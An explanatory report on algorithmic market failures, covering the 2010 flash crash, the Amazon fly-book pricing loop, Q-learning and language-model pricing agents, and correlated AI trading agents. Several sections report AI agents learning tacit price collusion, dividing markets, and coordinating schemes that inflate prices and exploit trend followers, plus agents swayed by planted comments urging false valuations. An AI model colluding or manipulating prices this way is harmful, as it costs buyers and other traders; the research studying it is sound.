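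Yueshen summarised the study in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*. Trading in US shares was spread across a dozen exchanges and other venues, and before the crash, prices for the same securities began to differ between them. The shares in which arbitrage failed first also crashed first. When the gap was widest, a trader could have bought the E-mini for over 1 per cent less than others were bidding for SPY.

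Many people blamed Waddell & Reed for the crash, but the firm was also one of the larger losers. It sold most of its contracts after arbitrage had broken down, when it depended largely on buyers in Chicago. Menkveld and Yueshen used the firm's own trading data to estimate that this cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or about 2.4 to 5.6 per cent of the order's value.

Aldrich and colleagues checked the link in another way. They measured how SPY's order book on the Nasdaq exchange, in New Jersey, responded when the E-mini's price changed in Chicago. It normally adjusted within seven or eight milliseconds, close to the time a signal needs to travel between the two. Their results and Menkveld and Yueshen's estimates give this sequence:

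- About 2:41 to 2:42: the E-mini begins its steep fall.
- 2:44:27: arbitrage breaks down, though Nasdaq still responds to Chicago.
- 2:45:28: trading in the E-mini pauses, and from then on Nasdaq shows no measurable response.
- 2:53:33: price gaps large enough for arbitrage disappear.
- About 2:55: Nasdaq responds normally again.

If these times are right, the break between the E-mini and SPY came too late to have started the fall. It could have deepened the fall in the last minute, when the price dropped fastest, and it probably prolonged the disorder afterwards. Yueshen suggests that tracking price gaps between venues might give investors a few minutes' warning, but the gap between the E-mini and SPY came only 61 seconds before the low.

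A broken cable probably did not cause the break, since messages were still getting through between the two markets. Aldrich and colleagues suspect that arbitrageurs reached their firms' limits on how much they could hold. As the price fell, they kept buying futures and selling SPY, and they could not close out these positions while the market moved only one way. Once enough firms had reached their limits, nobody was left to close the price gap between the markets. This is a conjecture, as the study has no data on the firms' limits.

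The same researchers found that reports of some SPY trades reached the public record later and later as the crash began, so traders relying on it saw old prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were marked as late, and the recovery began almost immediately. The pause in Chicago happened at nearly the same time, so it is hard to tell which of the two mattered. Heavy trading may have caused the delay. The researchers call these findings preliminary.

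If broken links between markets were the main cause, exchanges would need to coordinate their trading halts and monitor those links as closely as they monitor prices. A halt that steadies one market could also cut it off from the others.

### Order flow that market makers feared

A market maker loses money when it trades with someone who knows more, such as a seller who expects bad news and sells contracts just before their price drops. Economists call a stream of orders "toxic" when it is likely to cause such losses. A market maker that suspects toxic orders may widen the gap between its buying and selling prices or leave the market.

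Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, argued that orders had become increasingly toxic in the hours and days before the crash, and that it might not have happened if market makers had stayed in the market. Their evidence was the volume-synchronised probability of informed trading (VPIN). This measure divides trading into buckets of equal volume, here 40,000 contracts, and estimates how much of each bucket came from eager buyers and how much from eager sellers. If buyers account for 28,000 contracts and sellers for 12,000, the imbalance is 16,000 out of 40,000, or 0.4. VPIN is the average imbalance over recent buckets. Easley and his colleagues said that it reached a record high by 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the large order began, and they proposed a futures contract on VPIN that market makers could use to insure themselves.

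Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated VPIN from a complete record of E-mini trades since January 2008. It rose from below 0.40 early on 6 May to about 0.53 just before the crash, but it had passed that level on 26 earlier days, about once a month, so an alarm set at 0.53 would have given 26 false warnings. VPIN reached its highest level only after the crash.

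Their other objection is to how VPIN separates buying from selling. The original version counts all trades in a minute as purchases if the price rose during that minute and as sales if it fell. When trading is slow, a bucket takes many minutes to fill, and the "buying" and "selling" minutes largely cancel out. When trading is fast, one or two minutes may fill a bucket and make it look very lopsided.

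The table shows how strong this effect can be with no informed trading. Its figures assume that every minute has the same volume and that a coin toss decides whether each minute counts as buying or selling.

| Minutes needed to fill a bucket | Average imbalance |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

VPIN can rise simply because the market is busy. Andersen and Bondarenko found that trading intensity explained almost all of its systematic variation. When they grouped trades into small blocks of equal volume instead of by minute, VPIN rose before the crash but did not reach an extreme level, and its correlation with price swings turned negative.

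VPIN's inventors, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, had by then changed their method, introducing a new way to classify trades in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* (2012). In their 2014 rejoinder, also titled *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, they accused their critics of attacking "a methodology we do not advocate". This answers only part of the criticism, because Andersen and Bondarenko had tested the newer version too and found that it had passed its pre-crash level on 49 earlier days. In *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013), they reported that VPIN added nothing to forecasts of price swings once they took current volume and volatility into account.

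Their criticism weakens the case for VPIN as a warning signal, but market makers may still have feared informed sellers, and some firms in the share markets feared news they had not yet heard. In the E-mini, though, Kirilenko and colleagues found that market makers kept the contracts they had bought until after the pause. These market makers seem more likely to have reached their limits than to have fled. If fear was still the main cause, the remedy would be to give market makers better and faster information so they could tell a clumsy seller from an informed one.

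### Navinder Sarao's fake orders

In 2015 the CFTC and the US Department of Justice accused Navinder Sarao, who traded E-mini contracts from London, of contributing to the crash through spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone can accept them. A large block of fake sell orders makes it seem that many people want to sell. Other traders may then lower their prices, and the spoofer can profit from the fall.

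According to the charges, Sarao's program typically offered 600 contracts at each of the fourth to seventh best selling prices, 2,400 in all. The orders were far enough from the current price that they were unlikely to trade, and the program moved them as the price moved. Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement. Neither offence required prosecutors to prove that his orders caused the crash.

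Aldrich and colleagues, writing before Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing, doubted that his orders had caused the crash. The order book for 6 May looks as one would expect if the charges were true. In the hour before the crash, sell orders far outnumbered buy orders, but only at prices some way from the best one. But the book looked similar on several days in late April and early May, when there was no crash.

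The researchers also used 34 trading days from 2010 and 2011 to estimate how such orders affect the price over the next five seconds. An extra 2,400 contracts at the fourth to seventh levels lowered the price by at most 0.0135 basis points, where a basis point is a hundredth of a per cent. The market fell by about 500 basis points in the crash, roughly 37,000 times as much. A second method, which followed the effect for two minutes, also produced very small estimates. The effect at those levels was statistically significant only when the sample included 6 May. This could happen if Sarao's program was running on a day when prices fell for other reasons.

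Terrence Hendershott, an expert for the government, had concluded that imbalances in the order book do affect later prices. The disagreement is hard to settle because estimates from mostly ordinary days may not apply to a market that is close to breaking down. Orders that normally have no effect could have mattered if some algorithms were monitoring that part of the book and withdrew in response. Aldrich and colleagues concede that nobody can now disprove this, but argue that even if it happened, Sarao could not have foreseen the result.

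If Navinder Sarao's spoofing was the main cause of the crash, the obvious remedy would be to police spoofing better. It would also mean that one man with a fairly small trading operation could briefly bring down the American stock market, which is more worrying than the fraud itself.

### Was there no single culprit?

In all of these explanations, the traders who normally stand between buyers and sellers were unable or unwilling to absorb a burst of selling, and their attempts to protect themselves added to the pressure. High-frequency traders sold to keep their holdings small. Arbitrageurs may have stopped trading because they reached their limits, and market makers may have withdrawn for fear of losses. The explanations differ mainly over which of these reactions mattered most and what triggered them.

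Commissioner Chilton wrote that there was "no one culprit", which could mean that no participant was enough to cause the crash alone. The evidence supports that claim fairly well. Waddell & Reed had sold as many contracts more slowly on an earlier day without a crash. The high-frequency traders were buying at first. Arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY broke down after the steep fall had started, and the measured effect of orders like Sarao's is very small.

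Nobody has shown that the crash would have been the same if any one participant had been removed. It might well not have happened if Waddell & Reed had spread its order over five hours, and it might have been milder if high-frequency traders had been willing to hold 20,000 contracts instead of 4,000. Both can be true, because an event can have several necessary causes. To divide responsibility between them, researchers would have to know how every other algorithm would have acted in a different market, but trading records cover only what the algorithms did in this one.

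Aldrich and colleagues suggest that the market may have been in a critical state, like a sandpile on which one more grain can start an avalanche. In that case, any of millions of actions could have set off the crash, and identifying the one that did would do little to prevent another. They do not test this idea, and it fits poorly with their own conclusion that the size of Waddell & Reed's order, the way it was carried out, and the unsettled market are together enough to explain the crash.

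## Pricing and trading algorithms that react to each other

Interactions between algorithms are easier to study in systems simpler than the US markets of 2010. In an online shop, an observer can sometimes work out two sellers' rules from their prices, and in a simulation the researchers write the programs themselves. In these systems, prices can either keep moving away from any sensible value or settle at a steady level that is too high for buyers.

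### The $23 million book about flies

In April 2011, a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory at Berkeley looked on Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's 1992 book on developmental biology, which was out of print. Eisen reported in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011) that used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of two new ones cost $1,730,045.91. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives the price of the other as $2,198,177.95.

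Eisen kept reloading the page until he understood the pattern. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.268 (0.9983 × 1.270589), an increase of nearly 27 per cent.

The table starts from the first prices and applies the two factors.

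| Round | profnath ($ million) | bordeebook ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.73 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 2.19 | 2.79 |
| 2 | 2.78 | 3.54 |
| 5 | 5.68 | 7.22 |
| 10 | 18.65 | 23.70 |

Bordeebook's price passes $23 million in the tenth round. This fits the period over which Eisen followed the prices, which was 8 to 18 April according to a CNN report quoted in January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011). He recorded the peak of $23,698,655.93 on the 18th.

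The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook's price followed, falling to $134.97. Under the same rules, the price would take 51 rounds, or about seven weeks, to pass $23 million again. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) lists the book at $237.19 on 23 April. The price was climbing again, but the old factors would not produce exactly that figure, so one of the sellers may have changed something.

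Each rule made some sense for its seller. Eisen assumed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. He suspected that bordeebook had no copy and was counting on its better customer ratings to attract buyers. It would have to buy the book elsewhere to fill an order, so it needed to charge a good deal more than its rival. Against a competitor with a fixed price, either program would have set one price and kept it.

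### When a pricing loop runs away

The same calculation works for any two sellers who price by multiplying. Let a and b be their factors and p(0) the second seller's starting price. After n rounds its price is:

p(n) = (ab)ⁿ × p(0)

If the product ab is above 1, the price grows without limit. If it equals 1, the price stays the same, and if it is below 1, the price shrinks towards zero. Two sellers who both used profnath's rule would have a product of about 0.9966, and their prices would halve in 204 rounds. With three or more sellers in a ring, each setting its price from the next seller's, the outcome depends on the product of all their factors.

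Adding a fixed amount c to the price in every round, for example to cover postage, changes the outcome only when ab is 1 or less. If ab equals 1, the price rises by c every round. If ab is below 1, the price settles at c/(1 − ab) instead of shrinking towards zero. The simplified selling loop of the 2010 crash has the same form, with 0.09(1 + k) in place of ab.

A seller can't tell from its own factor whether its rule is safe. Bordeebook's 1.27 would be stable against a rival that charged 75 per cent of its price, because the product of the two factors would be about 0.95. Against a rival that charged 80 per cent, the product would be about 1.02 and the price would keep rising. A seller can set a maximum price on its own, but Eisen noted that neither program seemed to have such a "sanity check".

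### How a program learns to set prices

Prices that stay moderately too high can cost buyers more than a runaway price, which is easier to notice and which buyers can refuse to pay. In tacit collusion, sellers hold prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Economists have studied whether algorithms can learn to do this by themselves, mostly using Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method.

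A Q-learning program keeps a table with one row for each situation it may face and one column for each price it may charge. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit, both immediate and future, from charging that price in that situation. In every period the program takes four steps:

1. It finds the row for the current situation, such as the prices that both firms charged in the previous period.
2. It usually chooses the price with the highest estimate in that row, but sometimes picks one at random to gather information.
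3. It records the profit it made and the new situation.
4. It updates the cell it has just used.

The update follows this formula:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate, α, is the weight given to the latest experience, and δ is the weight given to future profit relative to profit today. Suppose the old estimate is 4, the profit is 0.3 and the best estimate in the new situation is 5. With α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95, the term in brackets is 5.05 and the new estimate is about 4.16. The update requires no knowledge of the program's customers or its rival, but it changes only one cell at a time, so the program learns slowly.

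### High prices without an agreement

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let pricing programs compete in a simulated market. In the basic version, two firms with identical costs sold similar products. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period, so it had 225 possible situations and 3,375 combinations of situation and price to learn about. Each firm would charge about 47 per cent above cost under competition, and the markup would be about twice as large under perfect collusion.

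The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. They measured the outcome by how far profits had moved from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The gain was between 70 and 90 per cent in all the settings tested. Prices were almost always above the competitive level, though rarely as high as a monopolist's. Nobody had told the programs to collude, and they could not communicate with each other.

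High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn. Calvano and colleagues raise this doubt about an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in which programs without memory restricted their output, and so raised prices, even more than programs with memory. Economists usually reserve "collusion" for cases in which sellers reward high prices and punish undercutting. To check for this, Calvano and colleagues removed their own programs' memory, so that the programs could not punish a rival for an earlier price cut. The profit gain almost disappeared. It also fell from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent when the researchers lowered δ, the weight placed on future profit, from 0.95 to 0.35.

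With their memory intact, the programs learned to answer a price cut with cuts of their own for a limited time, then gradually return to the high price. An invented example shows why this can keep prices up. Suppose each firm earns 10 per period at the high price and 6 at the competitive one, while a firm that undercuts its rival earns 14 until the rival responds. Undercutting for one period gains the firm 4. If two periods of low prices follow, it loses 8, or about 7.4 after discounting at 0.95, so undercutting reduces its total profit. A faster response deters undercutting more, because the firm has less time to earn the extra profit.

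### Margins at German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had detailed price data but no record of which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in the stations' behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, describe the method in a shorter article of the same name. The researchers tracked how many times a day a station changed its prices, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how it reacted to changes in the crude oil price and in local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the four measures shifted within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met the test, and most of the shifts happened in the summer of 2017.

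Stations that adopted the software may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their profits. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it as a sign of whether the brand's headquarters supported its use. A brand-wide decision should depend less on conditions at any one station.

| Stations | Estimated effect on margins |
|---|---|
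| All adopters | Up about 15% |
| Adopters with no local competitor | No increase |
| Markets of two or three stations, only some adopting | No increase |
| Markets of two or three stations, all adopting | Up almost 40% |

These are percentages of the station's margin, not of the pump price. If the margin were 10 cents a litre, a 40 per cent increase would cost the driver 4 cents a litre. An earlier working paper by Assad gave lower figures, 9 per cent overall and 28 per cent in two-station markets where both stations adopted pricing algorithms, so the size of the increase is less certain than the fact that margins rose.

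Better forecasting alone does not easily explain this pattern. If the software had only predicted demand well, it should also have helped stations without a competitor, and its benefit should not have depended on whether a rival used it too. Where all stations had adopted the software, they became more likely to cut prices immediately after a competitor did, but no more likely to follow an increase. This resembles the punishments in the simulations, although a station may also match a price cut to keep its customers.

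Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies involved. They also could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same software. If the stations did, the software might have coordinated prices through shared information, which is different from separate programs learning to avoid a price war.

### Language models as price setters

A shop could give a language model its sales figures and ask it to choose prices, without first training it on that market. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, revised August 2026) tested such agents in simulated markets with a few sellers. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. The researchers found similar results in auctions.

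According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues also asked whether this happened without any instruction to collude, and what caused it. They identified concern about price wars as one factor. Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, so an agent may avoid cutting its price without having experienced a price war.

Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions substantially affected how high the prices went, so the size of the effect in real shops is hard to predict. A shop owner could also raise prices above the competitive level through an ordinary choice of words, without intending to or knowing it.

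Agents can collude by dividing a market between them as well as by charging the same high price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents divided a market in which they sold several products and chose how much of each to supply, while total supply determined the prices. A buyer in such a market may see several sellers but have little choice for any one product.

### The objection that learning takes too long

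An obvious objection to the Q-learning experiments is that the programs learned slowly. At mid-range settings, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed 850,000 periods on average before their behaviour settled. In a real market, the time this takes would depend on how often firms change their prices.

| One price change every | Time for 850,000 changes |
|---|---|
| Day | About 2,300 years |
| Hour | 97 years |
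| Minute | 19 months |

Early on, the programs choose most of their prices at random, which few businesses would tolerate. The market must also stay much the same throughout, but in reality costs and demand change and competitors come and go. A program also has trouble learning while its competitor is still experimenting. Clark and Ershov note that some combinations of different algorithms may make a market more competitive.

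Calvano and colleagues accept that the time scale is an open issue. They deliberately chose slow learners to show that collusion was possible, and they point out that prices began to rise long before the programs settled. Collusion persisted when the firms had different costs or when demand varied at random. It weakened with more competitors but remained substantial with three or four.

Software makers can shorten the process by first training their programs on past prices, sales and costs, as commercial programs do according to Clark and Ershov. This answers only part of the objection, because past data can't show how a rival's new program will react to prices that nobody has charged yet.

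Fish and colleagues' results are stronger evidence against the objection, because their agents reached high prices quickly. Competing shops may also meet the condition that rivals be similar, since they can use the same language model.

Some apparent collusion may come from poor learning and be fairly easy to remove. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes "spontaneous coupling", in which a statistical link forms between programs as they learn. In its model of online advertising auctions, the programs come to divide the search keywords among the advertisers. The link disappears if the auction's designer gives the programs enough feedback to help them learn.

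In a separate article on antitrust policy, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues called algorithmic collusion "a real risk, the seriousness of which is still difficult to assess". The objection is a good reason not to expect simple Q-learning programs to raise prices in a changing market, but it is much less convincing for language models. It also does not account for the higher margins in Germany, although nobody has shown that learned punishments caused them.

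### Traders that learn to hold back

Collusion works differently in a financial market, where a speculator profits from knowing something that others do not. A trader who learns that a share is worth more than its price will want to buy, but heavy buying pushes the price up and uses up the advantage. If several traders have the same information, each has a reason to buy before the others do, even though together they would earn more by buying less.

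Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which the informed speculators were Q-learning programs. The programs held back their trading and made profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026), a paper for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein explains that two different mechanisms produced this result, depending on the amount of noise in the market, meaning trading unrelated to the asset's value.

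When there was little noise, the programs learned to treat an unusually large price movement as a sign that someone had traded too aggressively. They then traded aggressively themselves, which punished that trader. Goldstein calls this "artificial intelligence".

When there was a lot of noise, the restraint came from a learning error, which he calls "artificial stupidity". If a bold trade lost money through bad luck, the program would rate it poorly and stop trying it. All the programs became too cautious, which happened to raise their profits. At moderate noise levels, neither mechanism led to collusion.

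Both mechanisms made the market less liquid and its prices less informative. A regulator looking for punishments would find them only in the first, though both leave other traders worse off.

### Traders that exploit trend followers

In a second study, the same three researchers gave the programs a way to plan by estimating how a trade made now will affect later prices. The simulated market also contains investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) brought the work to a wider audience.

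In the simulations, good news raises the asset's true value. The AI speculators buy together and push the price above that value. Trend followers see the rise and buy too, and the speculators sell as the price comes back down. Goldstein's slides for the forum (2026) describe the end of this sequence as a "crash-like reversal".

Coordinating such a scheme is harder than holding back, according to the abstract of *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026). Once the price is far above the true value, each speculator is tempted to sell before the others. If the price never rises far enough, the others can do little to punish someone who didn't take part. The programs overcame both problems, again without communicating, by using rules that combined several price triggers. When trend following was strong, their strategies made the simulated market significantly more fragile.

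A simple calculation, which is not the researchers' own model, shows why the strength of trend following matters. Suppose that for every point the price rises, trend followers buy enough to raise it by another g points in the next round. An initial rise of one point then leads to a total rise of 1 + g + g² + …, which equals 1/(1 − g) when g is below 1. The total is 1.25 points if g is 0.2 and 5 points if g is 0.8. If g is above 1, each rise is larger than the last, as with the price of the fly book, at least until the trend followers run out of money.

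De Long and colleagues showed that rational human speculators may also amplify trend followers' trades. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) cites this earlier work and derives the same result for learning agents in a market where a program sets prices by formula. It also concludes that regulators need statistics that track how price changes follow one another over time.

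Unlike the firms that sold or paused in 2010 to limit their risk, the simulated speculators profit from the price swing, so their operators would have less reason to stop them.

Goldstein argues that these results should carry over well to real markets because being in an experiment does not change how an algorithm trades, as it can with people. But the simulated market may still differ from a real one, where the trend followers might learn from their losses and other traders might bet against the bubble. Goldstein also notes that researchers lack data on which traders use which algorithms, and his slides suggest that human traders may still have an advantage in many cases.

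### Competition law and shared pricing software

Competition law in most countries targets communication between competitors. Existing law covers managers who agree to fix prices and use an algorithm to carry out the plan. But Clark and Ershov conclude that most jurisdictions' laws would not treat it as a violation if each firm independently bought a program and the programs learned to keep prices high.

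The focus on communication is practical, since high prices may come from high costs or strong demand, and investigators can't observe the pricing rules in managers' heads. Goldstein adds that regulators have generally assumed people would struggle to sustain collusion without communicating. The simulations suggest this assumption may not hold for algorithms.

When competitors use the same software, plaintiffs can make a more familiar argument, that the companies formed a hub-and-spoke arrangement, coordinating through a common partner rather than directly. By June 2023, plaintiffs had filed more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, an American company whose software helps landlords set rents, claiming that it allowed property owners to coordinate on higher prices. A similar suit from January 2023 accused Las Vegas hotel operators of using a program called Rainmaker to do the same. These suits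 allege coordination through a shared supplier, so a ruling against the companies would not settle what to do about separate programs that learn to collude.

Clark and Ershov discuss several proposals for dealing with collusion that involves no communication:

- Authorities could ban pricing rules that make collusion more likely.
- They could test programs in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any that keep prices high by punishing competitors' price cuts.
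- They could count which petrol stations use which software, to find out whether local competitors rely on the same supplier.
- Germany's Monopolies Commission suggested in 2018 that, if evidence of harm emerged, firms that broke competition law might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed. It also raised the possibility of making software suppliers liable.

Testing seems more promising than reading the code, because a language model has no explicit pricing rule to inspect. But a test with one set of instructions may not reliably predict how the same model will price with another, given how much small changes in wording affected the agents in Fish and colleagues' experiments. Authorities would also need to distinguish punishment from ordinary competition, since an immediate response to a rival's price cut can be either.

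## AI agents that react alike

The two booksellers' programs drove up a price because each reacted to the other. AI agents can also do harm together without reacting to one another. If a thousand agents read the same news report and each decides to sell, the price falls even if none has looked at the others' orders. This is correlated behaviour, in which many agents do the same thing at the same time because they share a model, data, instructions or signals.

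### What agents of different owners share

Operators usually get their language models from outside developers, and only a few of these developers are large. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of UK financial firms that received 118 responses. Three suppliers accounted for 44 per cent of the model providers that firms reported, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024). Consumer use is more concentrated. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites figures in which one provider had 80.5 per cent of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026.

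Models from different developers may still resemble one another, because they are trained on overlapping text and in similar ways. Kohli cites a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues in which the correlation between two leading models' measures of sentiment (how favourable a text sounds) was 0.78.

Similar instructions can also make agents react alike. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock exchange and told language-model agents to act as value investors, trend followers or market makers. The agents kept to their instructions even when this lost them money. If operators start from the same template, their agents may therefore make the same trades.

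Agents can also share a news feed, so one false report reaches all of them. *AI in Capital Markets*, a risk overview by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, lists poisoned data as a systemic risk.

Risk limits can make agents act at the same time even when they have nothing else in common. Two funds may use different models and hold opposite opinions, yet both sell on the same day because each has a rule to cut its holdings when prices swing too widely. Switching one fund to another language model would not remove this link. Before the crash of October 1987, according to Kohli, investors managed $60–90 billion of shares with "portfolio insurance", formulas that sold as prices fell.

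### Why adding agents does not cancel out errors

Suppose each of n agents buys or sells an amount that varies around zero with variance σ². Let r be the correlation between any two agents' amounts, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always move together. The variance of the total is the sum of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

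Var(average) = σ² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)r]

The first term in the brackets shrinks as the number of agents grows, but the second approaches r. If r is above zero, adding agents never reduces the variance of their average action below r times the variance of a single agent's action.

The table gives the standard deviation of the average, which is the square root of the variance, when a single agent's is 1.

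| Agents | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

Prices respond to the total of all orders, which varies much more when agents react alike. If each of 1,000 agents places an order with a standard deviation of 100 shares, the standard deviation of the total is about 3,200 shares when they act independently and about 55,000 when the correlation r between any two agents' orders is 0.3.

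If the actions of any two agents have correlation r, the average action of n agents varies as much as that of n/[1 + (n − 1)r] independent agents. This number approaches 1/r as n grows. At r = 0.3, a thousand agents and a million agents are both equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones.

The formula treats the correlation r as fixed, but r may be low on ordinary days and high on bad ones. A rule to sell after a 15 per cent loss has no effect on trading until the loss occurs, so a correlation measured in a calm market could be much lower than the correlation in a crash.

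### More capable models, more similar decisions

Whether correlation does harm depends on what the agents have in common. If a share is worth $120 and trades at $100, a thousand agents that all buy it bring the price closer to its value. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, therefore split each agent's action into two parts:

action = λ × (true value − price) + remainder

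Here λ measures how strongly an agent trades against a mispricing. The remainder is the part of the agent's trading that the gap between value and price does not explain, such as a response to a recent trend. The researchers apply the variance formula to the remainders. If the remainders are correlated, they can keep the price away from the asset's true value however many agents there are.

To measure the correlation, the researchers gave seven language models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI the same 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied the price gap, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered every scenario five times. The researchers averaged the answers, removed the part that the price gap explained, and compared what was left for each of the 21 pairs of models.

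The remainders were more alike in pairs of models that scored higher on general ability tests unrelated to finance. The variance of the average remainder could not fall below 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model. This implies a correlation of nearly 0.5 between models, so the average of even a very large group would vary about as much as the average of two independent traders.

Sharing a developer made no significant difference to how similar two models were. Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more developers would not address the main cause of correlated failures. The evidence for this is thin, because so few pairs could have shared a developer. Their list contains two models from each of the four companies, so there were at most four such pairs among the 21, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

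The link with capability is also less certain than it appears from the statistics, because each model appears in six of the pairs and the pairs are therefore not independent observations. In addition, the researchers removed only the response to the price gap, so two models that sensibly took the same useful analyst's view into account would still look correlated.

### When the shared information is false

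Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in a single asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. Language-model agents traded alongside noise traders, which bought and sold at random. In each simulation, all the agents ran on the same model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

The agents saw a noisy but unbiased estimate of the asset's value. The price stayed closer to that value as they replaced more of the noise traders. With only language-model agents in the market, the pricing error averaged between 1.3 and 2.1 points. Gemini had the smallest error because it placed the largest orders against a given mispricing.

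In a further test, every agent received eight comments per round, all claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high and telling agents to trade on a lower figure. When only language-model agents traded, the average pricing error was five to seven times that in a market of only noise traders. The share of orders that pushed the price towards its true value was 68 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54 per cent for Haiku and 42 per cent for Sonnet. It was 100 per cent for all three when the eight comments mixed good and bad news.

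The test is harsh because the comments told agents what to do as well as what to believe, and every agent saw every comment in every round. If the agents had seen different news, some of their errors would have cancelled out. The results still show that agents that normally correct prices can make them less accurate than random trading would.

The argument combines two separate experiments, one linking capability to correlation and the other linking shared false information to bad prices. Ross and colleagues did not directly test whether more capable models do more damage in a market, and three models with different trading styles could hardly settle the question.

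### Do AI agents follow the crowd?

Agents may also move together by copying one another. Economists call it herding when investors ignore what they privately know and follow the market. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested for herding with an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London and published in 2009.

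In one experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and eight traders take turns. Each sees the price, all earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time. Hansen and Lee gave closely matching instructions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro, and averaged the results.

In the first version of the game, traders always do best by following their own signal. In the second, they sometimes do better by following the crowd, because the market maker is unsure whether there is any news and adjusts the price too slowly.

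| Share of decisions | Professionals | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| First version: followed own signal | 46% | 61% |
| First version: same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% |
| Second version: followed own signal | 51% | 97% |
| Second version: same trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0% |

When AI agents did ignore their signals in the first version, they traded against the crowd. They relied too heavily on their own information. In nearly two-thirds of their explanations, they calculated the asset's value from their signal alone, which gives 70 after a good signal, and overlooked what earlier trades had revealed.

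This changed when the researchers steered the agents by telling them when herding would be profitable. In the second version of the game, the steered agents herded in 47 per cent of decisions, and their average winnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. Hansen and Lee expect financial firms to tune their agents for profit in a similar way, so the steered agents may be the better guide to real trading.

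Another variation changed the signal colours so that red meant good news and green meant bad news. The agents then bought on bad news and sold on good news in a quarter of all decisions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so every time, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hardly affected. A newer model may therefore avoid an older model's mistake, but any mistake it still makes can appear in all its copies at once.

These results are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues. Each trader in the game has a separate signal, so traders who rely on their signals make partly independent mistakes. If all eight saw the same signal, they would place the same order without any herding. Hansen and Lee say their definition is narrower than the concern that widespread use of similar models will make markets more correlated, and they did not study that broader concern.

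### Few bubbles, with exceptions

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, used another classic experiment, one in which people usually create a price bubble. In each period, an asset pays a dividend of either 0.4 or 1, with equal probability, and cash earns 5 per cent interest. After 30 periods, traders receive 14 for each unit of the asset they hold. The asset is worth 14 throughout, because the average dividend is 0.7 and 0.7/0.05 is 14.

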